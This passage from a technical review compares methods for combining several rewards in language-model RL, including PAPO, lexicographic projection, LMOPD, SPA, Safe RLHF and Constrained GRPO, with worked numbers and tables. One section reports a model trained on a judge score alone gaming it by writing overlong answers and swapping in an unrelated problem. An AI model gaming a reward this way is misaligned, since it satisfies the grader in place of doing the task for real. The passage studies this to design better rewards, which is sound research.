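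Leng and colleagues acknowledge that all their evidence comes from one mixture of tasks, in which four of the five gated rewards concern length. They also point out that the order condition has no margin, so small differences in a noisy judge's scores remain decisive. Rounding the primary score into bands would turn some of these differences into ties, but they did not test this.

### Ranking only among correct answers

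Tan and colleagues' method, Process-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO), instead keeps the differences between correct answers and uses them to continue training after correctness stops providing a signal. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same abbreviation for a different method, which combines the primary advantage with secondary rewards without letting them reverse its sign.

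The secondary reward in the experiments of Tan and colleagues is the quality of the reasoning. A judge model reads each correct solution alongside a reference solution and gives it 1 if it is fully correct, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. With C for the set of correct answers in a group, the quality advantage of response i is

$$A^{\text{quality}}_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q_i-\mathrm{mean}_C(q)}{\mathrm{std}_C(q)} & \text{if } i \text{ is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

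where q is the judge's score. It is zero for the whole group if fewer than two answers are correct. PAPO adds this to the ordinary GRPO advantage for correctness.

Restricting the comparison to correct answers prevents a serious failure. When the team trained on the judge's score alone, the model learned to write very long answers, and its accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, fell to 2.4 per cent. On one number-theory problem, three responses switched to the same unrelated exercise about vectors and gave its answer. PAPO cannot reward such a response because its final answer is wrong.

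However, the restriction does not always preserve the priority order. Suppose half of the responses in a group of sixteen are correct, and one correct response has worse reasoning than the other seven, which are equally good. That response gets +0.97 for correctness and −2.47 for quality, or −1.51 in total, which is lower than the −0.97 each wrong answer gets. Tan and colleagues used groups of eight, where this reversal cannot occur.

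PAPO scored higher than training on correctness alone in 28 of 30 comparisons, across five models and six benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-7B reached 51.3 per cent with PAPO and 46.3 per cent with correctness alone. The benchmarks are scored by checking final answers or running code, so the judge's preferences cannot explain the gain. The judge also agreed with human markers on 94.6 per cent of the correct solutions they examined.

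An ordinary gate, which multiplies correctness by the quality score before GRPO normalises it, reached only 46.7 per cent. Tan and colleagues attribute this partly to a weak signal in all-correct groups. But in those groups the product equals the quality score, so the gate and PAPO give identical advantages. The difference must come from groups with both correct and wrong answers, where the gate gives a correct answer with fatally flawed reasoning the same reward as a wrong one, while PAPO still gives the correct answer credit for being correct.

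Leng and colleagues found that, on every model, PAPO had the lowest maths score of the seven existing methods they compared. On Qwen3-4B-Base it scored 39.1, against 41.3 for GDPO and 48.8 for CONCUR-T. They show that, apart from scale, PAPO keeps exactly the part of a secondary reward that the equal-score condition removes from a mixed maths group.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams used different secondary rewards. Leng and colleagues' version of PAPO ranked correct maths answers by length, not by the quality of their reasoning. Tan and colleagues ran a related test in which they replaced the judge's score with other numbers and left the rest of the method unchanged. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on OlympiadBench:

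| What ranked the correct answers | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GRPO on correctness alone) | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| Reasoning quality | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Length, with longer answers ranked higher | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| Random scores with three levels | 42.4% | 37.4% |

Ranking correct answers by random scores did worse than not ranking them, so giving all-correct groups some signal is not enough. Ranking by length helped briefly and then did harm. Tan and colleagues rewarded longer answers and Leng and colleagues rewarded shorter ones, and both found that this eventually reduced accuracy. A secondary reward among correct answers is therefore worth using only if it measures something that helps the policy solve other problems.

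### Why a gated length reward helped in one experiment and cost accuracy in another

In the maths test by Liu and colleagues, GDPO with a correctness gate on the length reward raised DeepSeek-R1-7B above its original accuracy. Leng and colleagues also used GDPO and a gate, but found that the length reward lowered maths scores by more than seven points. Both results can be true because Liu and colleagues compared a gated length reward with an ungated one, while Leng and colleagues compared it with no length reward. A gate removes the incentive to give short wrong answers but still favours shorter correct ones. Liu and colleagues' comparison does not include a model trained on correctness alone, which might have been more accurate than the gated one.

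The starting models also differed in how much their responses could be shortened. DeepSeek-R1-7B was already a reasoning model, and more than half of its responses exceeded the length limit, so training could remove a lot of text before it removed useful reasoning. The two Qwen models in Leng and colleagues' study had not yet been trained to reason, and such models often write longer reasoning as they learn to solve harder problems. For most maths prompts, the reference length was the average length of the untrained policy's correct answers, so a policy that learned to check its work and doubled the length of its answers would lose the entire length reward.

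The form of the length reward also affects whether correct answers tie. Liu and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward, so once every correct answer in a group was within 4,000 tokens, all of them received the same length reward and normalisation had no difference to enlarge. Leng and colleagues' reward falls gradually above the reference length, so it can separate correct answers whose lengths differ only slightly.

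Liu and colleagues also used DAPO's method of discarding groups. If they filtered on correctness alone, they removed the all-correct groups, where only the length reward distinguishes the answers. If they filtered on total reward, they removed only the groups that also tied on length.

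## Enforcing the order through teachers, gradients and preference data

A gate changes the rewards before the training algorithm combines them, and CONCUR changes the normalised scores. Other methods leave the scores unchanged and impose the priority order later, through the update to the policy's parameters, the choice of teacher model, or the preference data.

### Holding earlier rewards near their best

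The slack algorithm of Skalse and colleagues compares the available actions one by one. They also propose an algorithm that adjusts a policy's parameters directly. It maximises the top reward and records the level reached, then maximises the next reward while keeping the first within a small tolerance of that level, and so on down the list. For reward i, with θ for the parameters, the problem is

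$$\max_\theta K_i(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad K_j(\theta)\ge k_j-\tau\ \text{ for every } j<i,$$

where K_i is the estimated performance on reward i, k_j is the recorded level of reward j and τ is the tolerance. A multiplier λ_j enforces each limit. It rises while reward j is below its limit and falls towards zero while reward j is above it.

Solving these problems one after another would be slow, so the algorithm works on all of them at once, with smaller learning rates for lower-ranked rewards. The higher-ranked rewards then settle first. With β_i for the learning rate of reward i, each step follows a weighted sum of the gradients (a reward's gradient is the direction in which it rises fastest), and the weight on reward i is

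$$c_i=\beta_i+\lambda_i\sum_{j>i}\beta_j.$$

With two rewards and learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001, the weights equal the learning rates while the multiplier is zero. If the first reward drops below its limit and its multiplier climbs to 20, its weight rises to 0.03. The algorithm still uses weights, but they change when the first reward falls below its limit, so the designer does not have to find one fixed set that works throughout training.

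Skalse and colleagues prove that this method finds a lexicographically optimal policy, up to a small error, whenever the underlying algorithm finds an optimal policy for a single reward. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the policy is twice differentiable in its parameters. The learning rates must shrink towards zero, and each lower-ranked rate must become negligible relative to the one above it. For Proximal Policy Optimization, the result also assumes two-layer neural networks, and the error vanishes only as the networks' width grows without limit. A run of a few hundred steps on a large language model falls well outside these conditions.

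The experiments used small simulated tasks. In one, a car had to cross a busy junction, with avoiding collisions ranked above reaching the destination. Every algorithm tested had about as many collisions as a random driver, yet the cars still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues regard this as failing gracefully. A designer who ranked safety first might disagree, because once the first reward stops improving, the algorithm tries only to maintain its current level, however poor. By the same logic, a language model that could not learn to solve hard problems would then learn to answer them briefly.

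### Removing the conflicting part of an update

Gradient projection enforces the order without a multiplier. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the first and second rewards. A small step of size α in direction d changes reward i by about α times the dot product gᵢ·d. If g₁·g₂ is negative, a step along g₂ therefore lowers the first reward. Projection removes the part of g₂ that points against g₁:

$$d=g_2-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1.$$

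Suppose a policy has only two parameters, with g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 3). The dot product is −2, so the gradients conflict, and projection gives d = (0, 3). With a step size of 0.01, following g₂ would raise the second reward by about 0.10 and lower the first by 0.02. Following d would raise the second by 0.09 and leave the first unchanged. A weighted sum of the gradients would also avoid lowering the first reward here, but only if the second reward's weight were at most twice the first's.

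With three rewards, removing one conflict can bring back another. If the third gradient is (−1, −1), removing its conflict with g₁ leaves (0, −1). Removing the conflict with g₂ then gives (−0.3, −0.1), which conflicts with g₁ again.

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by finding, among the directions that conflict with no higher-ranked gradient, the one closest to the lowest-ranked gradient. It uses Dykstra's algorithm, which repeats the projections while keeping track of earlier corrections. In the example, the closest direction is zero, so no step is possible for the third reward. LPPG-RL then drops that reward for the update and projects the second reward's gradient instead, which gives (0, 3).

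A projected step can also leave the top reward stuck below its best value, since the step (0, 3) doesn't raise it. LPPG-RL therefore randomly chooses how many rewards to include in each update, starting from the top. With three rewards, about a third of the updates follow g₁ alone.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method only in a two-dimensional navigation task, not on language models. The agent had to stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach one or two goals, in that order of priority. When they swapped the priority of the two goals, the agent changed its route to favour the one now ranked higher. Without the random draw, the agent received more reward from the lower-ranked goal than from the higher-ranked one.

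Qiu and colleagues also ran Tercan and Prabhu's Lexicographic Projection Algorithm, an earlier projection method that relies on thresholds. With one goal, it earned more reward than LPPG-RL for reaching the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. With two goals, it got stuck on the first, which they attribute to the difficulty of setting thresholds without prior knowledge. The comparison comes from the designers of a competing method and covers one simple environment.

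Projection protects the first reward only approximately, because gradients change during a step, so a large step can still lower that reward. The convergence theorem for LPPG-RL limits the step size in proportion to gᵢ·d. That limit is zero when the direction, such as (0, 3), is exactly perpendicular to a higher-ranked gradient. The method also needs a separate gradient for every reward, which takes substantial computing resources for a network with billions of parameters.

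### Sending each response to a specialist teacher

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (Jang, Campos and Qi, 2026) applies both ideas, an ordered check and a projection, to language models. The method, LMOPD, comes from the AI company Cohere and the Montreal research institute Mila. It first trains several copies of a model by reinforcement learning, each specialised in one reward, then uses them as teachers for a single student.

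In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and a teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards that target. For a response of T tokens, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,q_t\right),$$

where s_t is the prompt plus the text so far and q_t is the target. Unlike a GRPO advantage, this signal can favour one token and correct the next.

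LMOPD chooses the teacher separately for each response:

1. The student writes eight responses to a prompt, and the scoring procedures give each response all its rewards.
2. The method checks the rewards in order of priority. A response fails a reward with discrete values, such as correctness, if it scores below the highest acceptable value. It fails a continuous reward, such as conciseness, if it scores below the group average.
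3. The teacher for the first failed reward supplies the target.
4. If the response fails nothing, the student's own probabilities are the target, so the response causes almost no change. This is self-distillation.

Suppose the running example has one teacher each for correctness, format and length, and wrong answers get zero for length, as in LMOPD's conciseness reward. The average length reward is then 0.406. C is wrong, so it goes to the correctness teacher, and D has broken format, so it goes to the format teacher. B passes those two checks, but its length reward of 0.25 is below average, so it goes to the length teacher. A passes all three checks, with a length reward of 0.625, so the student keeps its own probabilities.

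Unlike GRPO, LMOPD can still teach correctness when all eight answers are wrong, because it sends them all to the correctness teacher. With a continuous reward, some responses score below the average unless all the scores tie, so the length teacher can keep shortening answers that are already concise.

### Projection at the level of tokens

A length teacher may still discourage something the correctness teacher encourages, such as checking the result. LMOPD therefore projects the teachers' corrections. For each possible next token, a teacher's correction is its log-probability minus the student's, shifted so that the average correction under the student's probabilities is zero. If the chosen teacher's correction has a negative dot product with that of a higher-priority teacher, LMOPD removes the opposing part, using the same formula as for gradients.

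Suppose the student is equally likely to end its answer, check it or repeat an earlier step, and a single token starts each option. LMOPD multiplies the chosen teacher's correction by 0.9 before projecting it, which gives these invented numbers:

| Next token | Length teacher's correction × 0.9 | Correctness teacher's correction | After projection | Target without projection | Target with projection |
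|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the answer | +1.8 | −1 | +1.35 | 88% | 75% |
| Check the result | −0.9 | +2 | 0 | 6% | 20% |
| Repeat a step | −0.9 | −1 | −1.35 | 6% | 5% |

The dot product of the two corrections is −2.7. Projection cancels the push against checking and strengthens the push against repetition, which both teachers make less likely. This only partly protects the correctness teacher's preference, because the target for checking is 20 per cent, below the student's original 33 per cent. The target is lower because ending the answer has become much more likely.

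Jang and colleagues call LMOPD a local heuristic and do not claim that it guarantees an optimal policy. The projection handles one token at a time and gives rare and common tokens equal weight. It also makes only one pass through the higher-priority teachers, so a conflict can return, as it did with three gradients. But it avoids calculating a separate gradient for each teacher.

### What LMOPD gained with two and four teachers

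Jang and colleagues trained a Cohere model with about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, on a private set of maths problems. They tested it on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and a 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, with 50 responses per problem. A program checked the answers, and a judge model scored the reasoning for correctness, verification, clarity and efficiency.

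With two teachers, the priorities were, in order, correct answers, overall reasoning quality and conciseness. With four teachers, they were correct answers, correct reasoning, verification, efficiency and conciseness. In both cases, one teacher served the first two priorities.

The main measure is retained gain, which is the student's improvement over the starting model as a share of the best specialist's improvement. A student that matches the specialist scores 100 per cent. "Reasoning" below means overall quality when there are two teachers and correctness of the reasoning when there are four.

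| Method | Accuracy, 2 teachers | Reasoning, 2 | Conciseness, 2 | Accuracy, 4 teachers | Reasoning, 4 | Conciseness, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMOPD | 102.9% | 103.3% | 46.9% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 28.0% |
| LMOPD without projection | 95.3% | 97.3% | 43.5% | 54.0% | 69.5% | 39.7% |
| Random choice of teacher, no projection | 30.4% | 46.8% | 72.8% | −53.7% | −2.0% | 75.6% |
| Correctness gate | 70.0% | 40.2% | 49.1% | 57.1% | 55.7% | 25.2% |
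| Averaged specialists, more weight on correctness | 72.7% | 84.3% | 44.4% | 30.5% | 63.5% | 28.5% |
| GDPO, correctness weighted 25 to 1 | −31.5% | −2.4% | 90.5% | −25.7% | 5.6% | 46.3% |
| Top-priority specialist alone | 100% | 100% | 39.2% | 100% | 100% | 13.0% |

With two teachers, the student kept the full gains in accuracy and reasoning quality and acquired 46.9 per cent of the conciseness gain. With four teachers, it kept about 90 per cent of the top two gains. The next-best method for accuracy kept 57.1 per cent of that gain, and a different method kept 63.5 per cent of the gain in correct reasoning.

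The correctness gate gives the average of the three rewards only to correct answers. Jang and colleagues trained one model with the gate, using equal weights, and compared it with both versions of GDPO, which had no gate. With equal weights, GDPO shortened the average response from 16,300 to 6,200 tokens, and accuracy fell from 71.1 to 55.9 per cent. With correctness weighted 25 times as heavily, accuracy was 70.0 per cent, still below the starting model's.

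The random control, which assigned each response a random teacher, shows that the choice of teacher matters. The student became much more concise, but with four teachers its accuracy fell below the starting model's. Good teachers are not enough if they are assigned at random, because a wrong answer may get a teacher that trains brevity instead of accuracy.

Reporting results as a percentage of gain retained makes small differences in accuracy look large. With two teachers, the specialist raised accuracy only from 71.1 to 74.4 per cent, so one percentage point of accuracy corresponds to about 30 points of retained gain. In the four-teacher test, LMOPD reached 74.8 per cent accuracy and the correctness gate reached 73.4. Chance variation between training runs is also considerable, with three runs of the two-teacher version retaining 89, 103 and 120 per cent of the gain. The four-teacher results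 come from a single run, so the test needs repeating to confirm the 37-point benefit of projection.

Much of the conciseness gain with two teachers probably did not come from the conciseness teacher. The capability specialist alone, which was not trained for brevity, achieved 39.2 per cent of the gain. Every response sent to the conciseness teacher is also checked against the capability teacher, and only 0.6 per cent of responses were checked. Almost all responses therefore went to the capability teacher or to self-distillation, and projection was rarely applied.

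Jang and colleagues warn that strict routing can leave the later teachers with too few responses. The judge's instructions may have made this worse. They reserve full marks on verification, clarity and efficiency together for rare textbook solutions, so if the reasoning check required full marks, hardly any response could reach the conciseness teacher. A designer could lower that requirement or reserve a minimum share of responses for each teacher.

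The four-teacher student ended slightly below the starting model on verification (−6.8 per cent) and efficiency (−2.4 per cent), which the priority order permits. But the top-priority specialist beat the student on accuracy, reasoning and verification, and did worse only on efficiency and conciseness. Under the stated order, a designer should therefore prefer the specialist. LMOPD is worth using only if the designer will accept a small loss on the top-priority objective in exchange for shorter answers, which strict priority rules out.

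Distilling from specialists also takes more training steps than using a gate. The four specialists took 300 steps of reinforcement learning each, or 1,200 in total, and distillation took another 80. Training with the correctness gate took 300 steps in all.

### Putting the order into preference pairs

*SPA* (Self-Priority Alignment; Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) puts the priority order into the training data. It ranks harmlessness or honesty above helpfulness for questions such as what to do about thoughts of self-harm. Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. If the marking follows a priority order, the training algorithm itself needs no weights between the rewards.

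The model, rather than a person, labels the data. It writes several responses to each prompt and scores each one for harmlessness and helpfulness, using written definitions of both. Given all the responses and their scores, it then writes an improved version and scores that too.

Two filters remove unreliable material. One keeps a prompt only if the improved response scores higher than every sampled response on both qualities. The other uses the spread of the sampled scores a (harmlessness) and b (helpfulness), and keeps the prompt only if

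$$0<\mathrm{Var}(a)\,\mathrm{Var}(b)-\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)^2\le\tau.$$

A large value suggests that the model's scoring is unstable, and Huang and colleagues treat a value of zero as uninformative. But the value is also zero when the sampled responses are equally harmless and differ only in helpfulness. The filter therefore discards ties that should be broken by helpfulness.

From the remaining responses, SPA forms pairs in which the preferred response is more harmless, or equally harmless and more helpful. The two score gaps, added without regard to sign, must reach a minimum δ. For a preferred response y and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

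$$-\,w\,\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

averaged over all pairs. Here σ is the logistic function, β sets the scale and γ is a margin by which the preferred response should lead. Dividing by the lengths |y| and |y⁻| stops the model from favouring long responses. The weight w is larger when the total scores of the two responses are further apart:

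$$w=\left(\frac{\Delta}{\bar\Delta}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad \Delta=\left|a(y)+b(y)-a(y^-)-b(y^-)\right|,$$

where Δ̄ is the batch average and α is positive. This weight brings back a sum that the pair rule had avoided, as three invented pairs show:

| Preferred (harmless, helpful) | Rejected (harmless, helpful) | Gap for the minimum δ | Gap for the weight, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8 | 8, 7 | 2 | 2 |
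| 9, 6 | 8, 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 9, 2 | 8, 9 | 8 | 6 |

In the middle pair, gaining one point of harmlessness means losing one point of helpfulness. The more harmless response clearly wins under the priority order, but the pair has zero weight, so the model learns nothing from it. The last pair has a large weight and teaches the model to give up seven points of helpfulness for one of harmlessness. If that one point is an error in the model's scoring, the model learns to give up helpfulness for no real gain in harmlessness.

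Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 300 to 400 prompts per dataset and had GPT-4o score the results. On SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related prompts, Llama's harmlessness rose from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14. On HoneSet, a set of prompts about honesty, its honesty rose from 6.30 to 7.75 and its helpfulness barely changed. The gains did not always carry over to other datasets. After training on SafeRLHF, the model's harmlessness on WildGuard rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but its helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

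A version that labelled preference pairs by a weighted total, with harmlessness counting nine times as much as helpfulness, matched SPA's harmlessness on SafeRLHF but scored only 6.17 for helpfulness. This supports labelling pairs by priority order, though SPA's improved responses and filters may explain part of the difference. A variant of SPA that used another common loss, Direct Preference Optimization, scored 9.96 for harmlessness and 5.80 for helpfulness. A strict order would rank that variant above SPA, but most designers would probably still choose SPA, because it scores only 0.06 points lower for harmlessness and 1.34 points higher for helpfulness.

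SPA depends heavily on the model's judgement, because the same model writes, scores and improves the responses. If it mistakes a harmful answer for a harmless one, the pair ranks the wrong response first. The filters check whether the scores are stable and informative, but not whether they are right. Huang and colleagues compared Mistral's scores with GPT-4o's on 400 WildGuard samples, adding samples in order of how much their scores varied. Agreement dropped sharply once more than 32 per cent of the samples were included. Filtering does help, since removing the filters lowered both harmlessness and helpfulness by more than 0.1 points on SafeRLHF. However, if a model consistently misjudged certain responses, those errors would pass through both filters.

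## Constraints enforced by a learned multiplier

The multipliers in the algorithm of Skalse and colleagues hold each reward near the best level it has reached in training. In a constrained problem, the designer sets the level in advance. With R for the objective, C_k for the quantities to limit (called costs) and d_k for the thresholds, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k\ \text{ for } k=1,\ldots,K,$$

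where J is an average over prompts and responses. A minimum fits the same form. To require 95 per cent correct answers, the designer counts wrong answers as a cost and limits them to 5 per cent.

Lagrange's method turns each limit into a penalty with an adjustable price, the multiplier λ_k, which cannot be negative. The resulting function is called the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\left(J_{C_k}(\pi)-d_k\right).$$

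The policy maximises this function and the multipliers minimise it. If a policy exceeds a threshold, the bracket is positive, and raising λ_k lowers the Lagrangian without limit, so a policy that breaks a constraint cannot be the solution. If the policy is below the threshold, setting λ_k to zero minimises the Lagrangian and removes the constraint's term from the sum.

Training alternates two updates, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes:

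1. **Policy update.** With the multipliers held still, the policy trains on the reward minus each cost times its multiplier. The thresholds drop out because they are the same for every response.
2. **Multiplier update.** The algorithm measures the average cost of the current policy and, with step size η, sets

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\left(J_{C_k}-d_k\right)\right).$$

Suppose a designer allows 5 per cent of responses to break the format, the multiplier starts at 0 and the step size is 2. Three measurements then move it as follows:

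| Violation rate | Rate minus limit | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.15 | +0.30 | 0.30 |
| 15% | +0.10 | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| 4% | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.48 |

At a multiplier of 0.50, a badly formatted response has to score more than 0.50 higher on the objective to beat a well-formatted one. The multiplier falls slowly once the policy meets the limit. If the violation rate stayed at 4 per cent, the multiplier would need another 24 updates to reach zero, and violations would probably become more common long before that. If training settles, either the multiplier is zero and the average cost is at or below the threshold, or the multiplier is positive and the average cost is exactly at the threshold.

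### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, maximising helpfulness subject to a limit on harmfulness. The paper describes itself as the first to combine constrained reinforcement learning with human feedback on language models.

The Peking University team collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations. They then ranked the responses to a prompt twice, once for each quality. Clear instructions for making an illegal drug would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with one another 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety when they judged the two separately, but 61.7 per cent of the time when they gave a single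 overall preference.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset from a sibling project, contains 333,963 safety labels and 361,903 comparisons each for helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.7 per cent of the time, but on the two rankings only about 61 to 62 per cent.

The safety labels matter because a constraint needs a fixed zero. An ordinary reward model learns only from comparisons, so adding 10 to all its scores would fit the data equally well, and a threshold of 0 would mean nothing. Dai and colleagues therefore trained the cost model C on comparisons and labels together. For a more harmful response y_w and a less harmful one y_l, with s equal to +1 for unsafe and −1 for safe, the loss is the average of

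$$-\log\sigma\left(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\right)-\log\sigma\left(s_w\,C(y_w)\right)-\log\sigma\left(s_l\,C(y_l)\right),$$

where σ is the logistic function. The first term puts the responses in order. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it. A cost of 2 corresponds to an estimated 88 per cent probability that the response is unsafe. The cost model of the first training round classified 95.6 per cent of test responses correctly, and those of the next two rounds about 85 per cent.

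Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. They update the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C,$$

where α is the step size, k counts the updates, and J_C is a moving average of the cost minus the threshold. This rule reacts strongly when the multiplier is large and weakly when it is small. If α is 0.04 and the average cost is 5 above the threshold, a multiplier of 1 rises to 1.22, but a multiplier of 0.1 rises only to 0.102. After a long period of compliance, the penalty can therefore be slow to return.

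The policy update uses Proximal Policy Optimization, with separate advantages for reward and cost. It divides the combined loss by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier, so the reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost has a weight of λ/(1 + λ). The weights are equal when λ is 1, and the cost has 80 per cent of the total weight when λ is 4.

### Three rounds of training and the test against fixed weights

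The team started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and trained it in three rounds. In each round they collected new responses and judgements, trained new reward and cost models, and then updated the policy. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses to the prompt set. The threshold for the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

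Human evaluators compared the final model, Beaver-v3, with the other versions. Its Elo score, a rating computed from pairwise wins, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps correspond to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons. The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that annotators marked as harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent.

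These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new data and the attacks. Comparing the learned multiplier with fixed weights tests it more directly. Dai and colleagues trained policies on the reward minus ν times the cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and had GPT-4 compare the results with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the learned multiplier.

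In theory, a fixed weight could do just as well. For any given multiplier, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β has a known form, which Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, give as

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Each λ has only one such policy, and the policy changes smoothly with λ. This removes a difficulty with the hard prompt discussed earlier, where no fixed penalty per token made the 64 per cent mixture of the long correct answer B and the short wrong answer C the only optimum. If β is 0.1 and the reference model writes B and C equally often, a penalty of about 1/5,826 per token gives that mixture.

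In practice, a learned multiplier is therefore useful because it finds the right weight without a search. It can also do better than a fixed weight in a short run, because the weight that suits an unsafe starting model may be too high later in training. Dai and colleagues observed this in the third round, where the policy was already safe enough and training mainly kept it harmless while helpfulness improved.

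### What later work changed

Later methods keep the separate reward and cost but change the kind of limit, the models it applies to or how they enforce it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the framework to models that also process images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier that changes during training with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two methods that replace the limit on average cost: HC-RLHF, which requires the policy to be safe with high statistical confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

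*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Peking University's released reward and cost models to fine-tune a 70-million-parameter model, with an upper limit on the multiplier.

Another group of methods avoids the reinforcement-learning loop by building on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of response pairs. In C-DPO, the method of Liu, Zheng and Sun, reward and cost models score both responses in each pair. The algorithm relabels the pairs by reward minus λ times cost, runs DPO on them, estimates the resulting policy's average cost, adjusts λ and repeats. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, do without a reward model. They first run ordinary DPO on helpfulness pairs. They then use the increase in a response's probability from the reference model to the trained model in place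 of its helpfulness reward, and a second run on harmlessness pairs produces the final policy. This method trains two models instead of three, but it needs both sets of preference pairs, and updating λ also requires safety labels from people or a cost model.

In the reported results, the main advantage of these methods is that they need less computation. With a cost limit of 0 and λ at 0.4, C-DPO reached an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58. The first Safe RLHF model had a reward of 0.39 and a cost of −11.64, so it was much safer than the limit required and much less helpful, but the two methods started from different base models. C-DPO's average cost met the limit, but the standard deviation was 16.7, so many individual responses had costs above 0.

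Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with fixed multipliers from 1 to 4. Their adaptive version started from the model trained with a fixed multiplier of 2 and used the released Safe RLHF cost model. It improved clearly in less than an hour of further training. On test prompts from the Safe RLHF data, both versions still did worse than Beaver-v3, which needs more memory to train.

Their convergence theorem applies to a policy drawn at random from all the iterations, but developers normally keep the policy from the last iteration. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap with a modified update.

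### How GRPO's normalisation distorts a multiplier

Safe RLHF applies the multiplier to separate advantages for reward and cost, whereas GRPO normally adds reward and cost together before normalising. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding before normalising interferes with the multipliers.

They use costs that are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so each threshold is simply a violation rate. Let S be the combined score, σ_S its standard deviation within the group and σ_{C_k} the standard deviation of cost k. If GRPO normalises S, the weight that cost k actually has on its normalised scale is

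$$\tilde\lambda_k=\lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S}.$$

The same formula gives the effective weight of the reward. σ_S depends on every multiplier and on the covariances between the reward and the costs, so changing one multiplier changes the effective weight of every term.

Suppose one response in a group of eight violates a constraint, so the standard deviation of the cost is 0.331. The reward has a weight of 1, and is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the effective weights when four answers are correct, including the one that violates the constraint, and when all eight are correct.

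| Correct answers | Multiplier | Effective weight of reward | Effective weight of constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.68 |
| 4 of 8 | 4 | 0.41 | 1.08 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.1, 1 or 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the half-correct group, raising the multiplier from 1 to 4 increases the constraint's effective weight by only 58 per cent and cuts the reward's by 60 per cent. A second constraint would also lose 60 per cent of its effective weight, even though its own multiplier had not changed. Groups without a violation keep their original weights. Over a whole batch, this difference between groups shifts the balance between the reward and the other constraints.

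When every answer is correct, the size of the multiplier has no effect. The response with the violation gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the multiplier is 0.1 or 4, for the same reason that a fixed weight on length cancelled when all the answers to a problem were wrong. Updates that lower the multiplier therefore don't reduce the pressure on the policy.

Girgis and colleagues' remedy, Constrained GRPO, is to normalise each part first and apply the multipliers afterwards:

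$$A_i=\lambda_R\,\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R}-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,\frac{C_{k,i}-\bar C_k}{\sigma_{C_k}},$$

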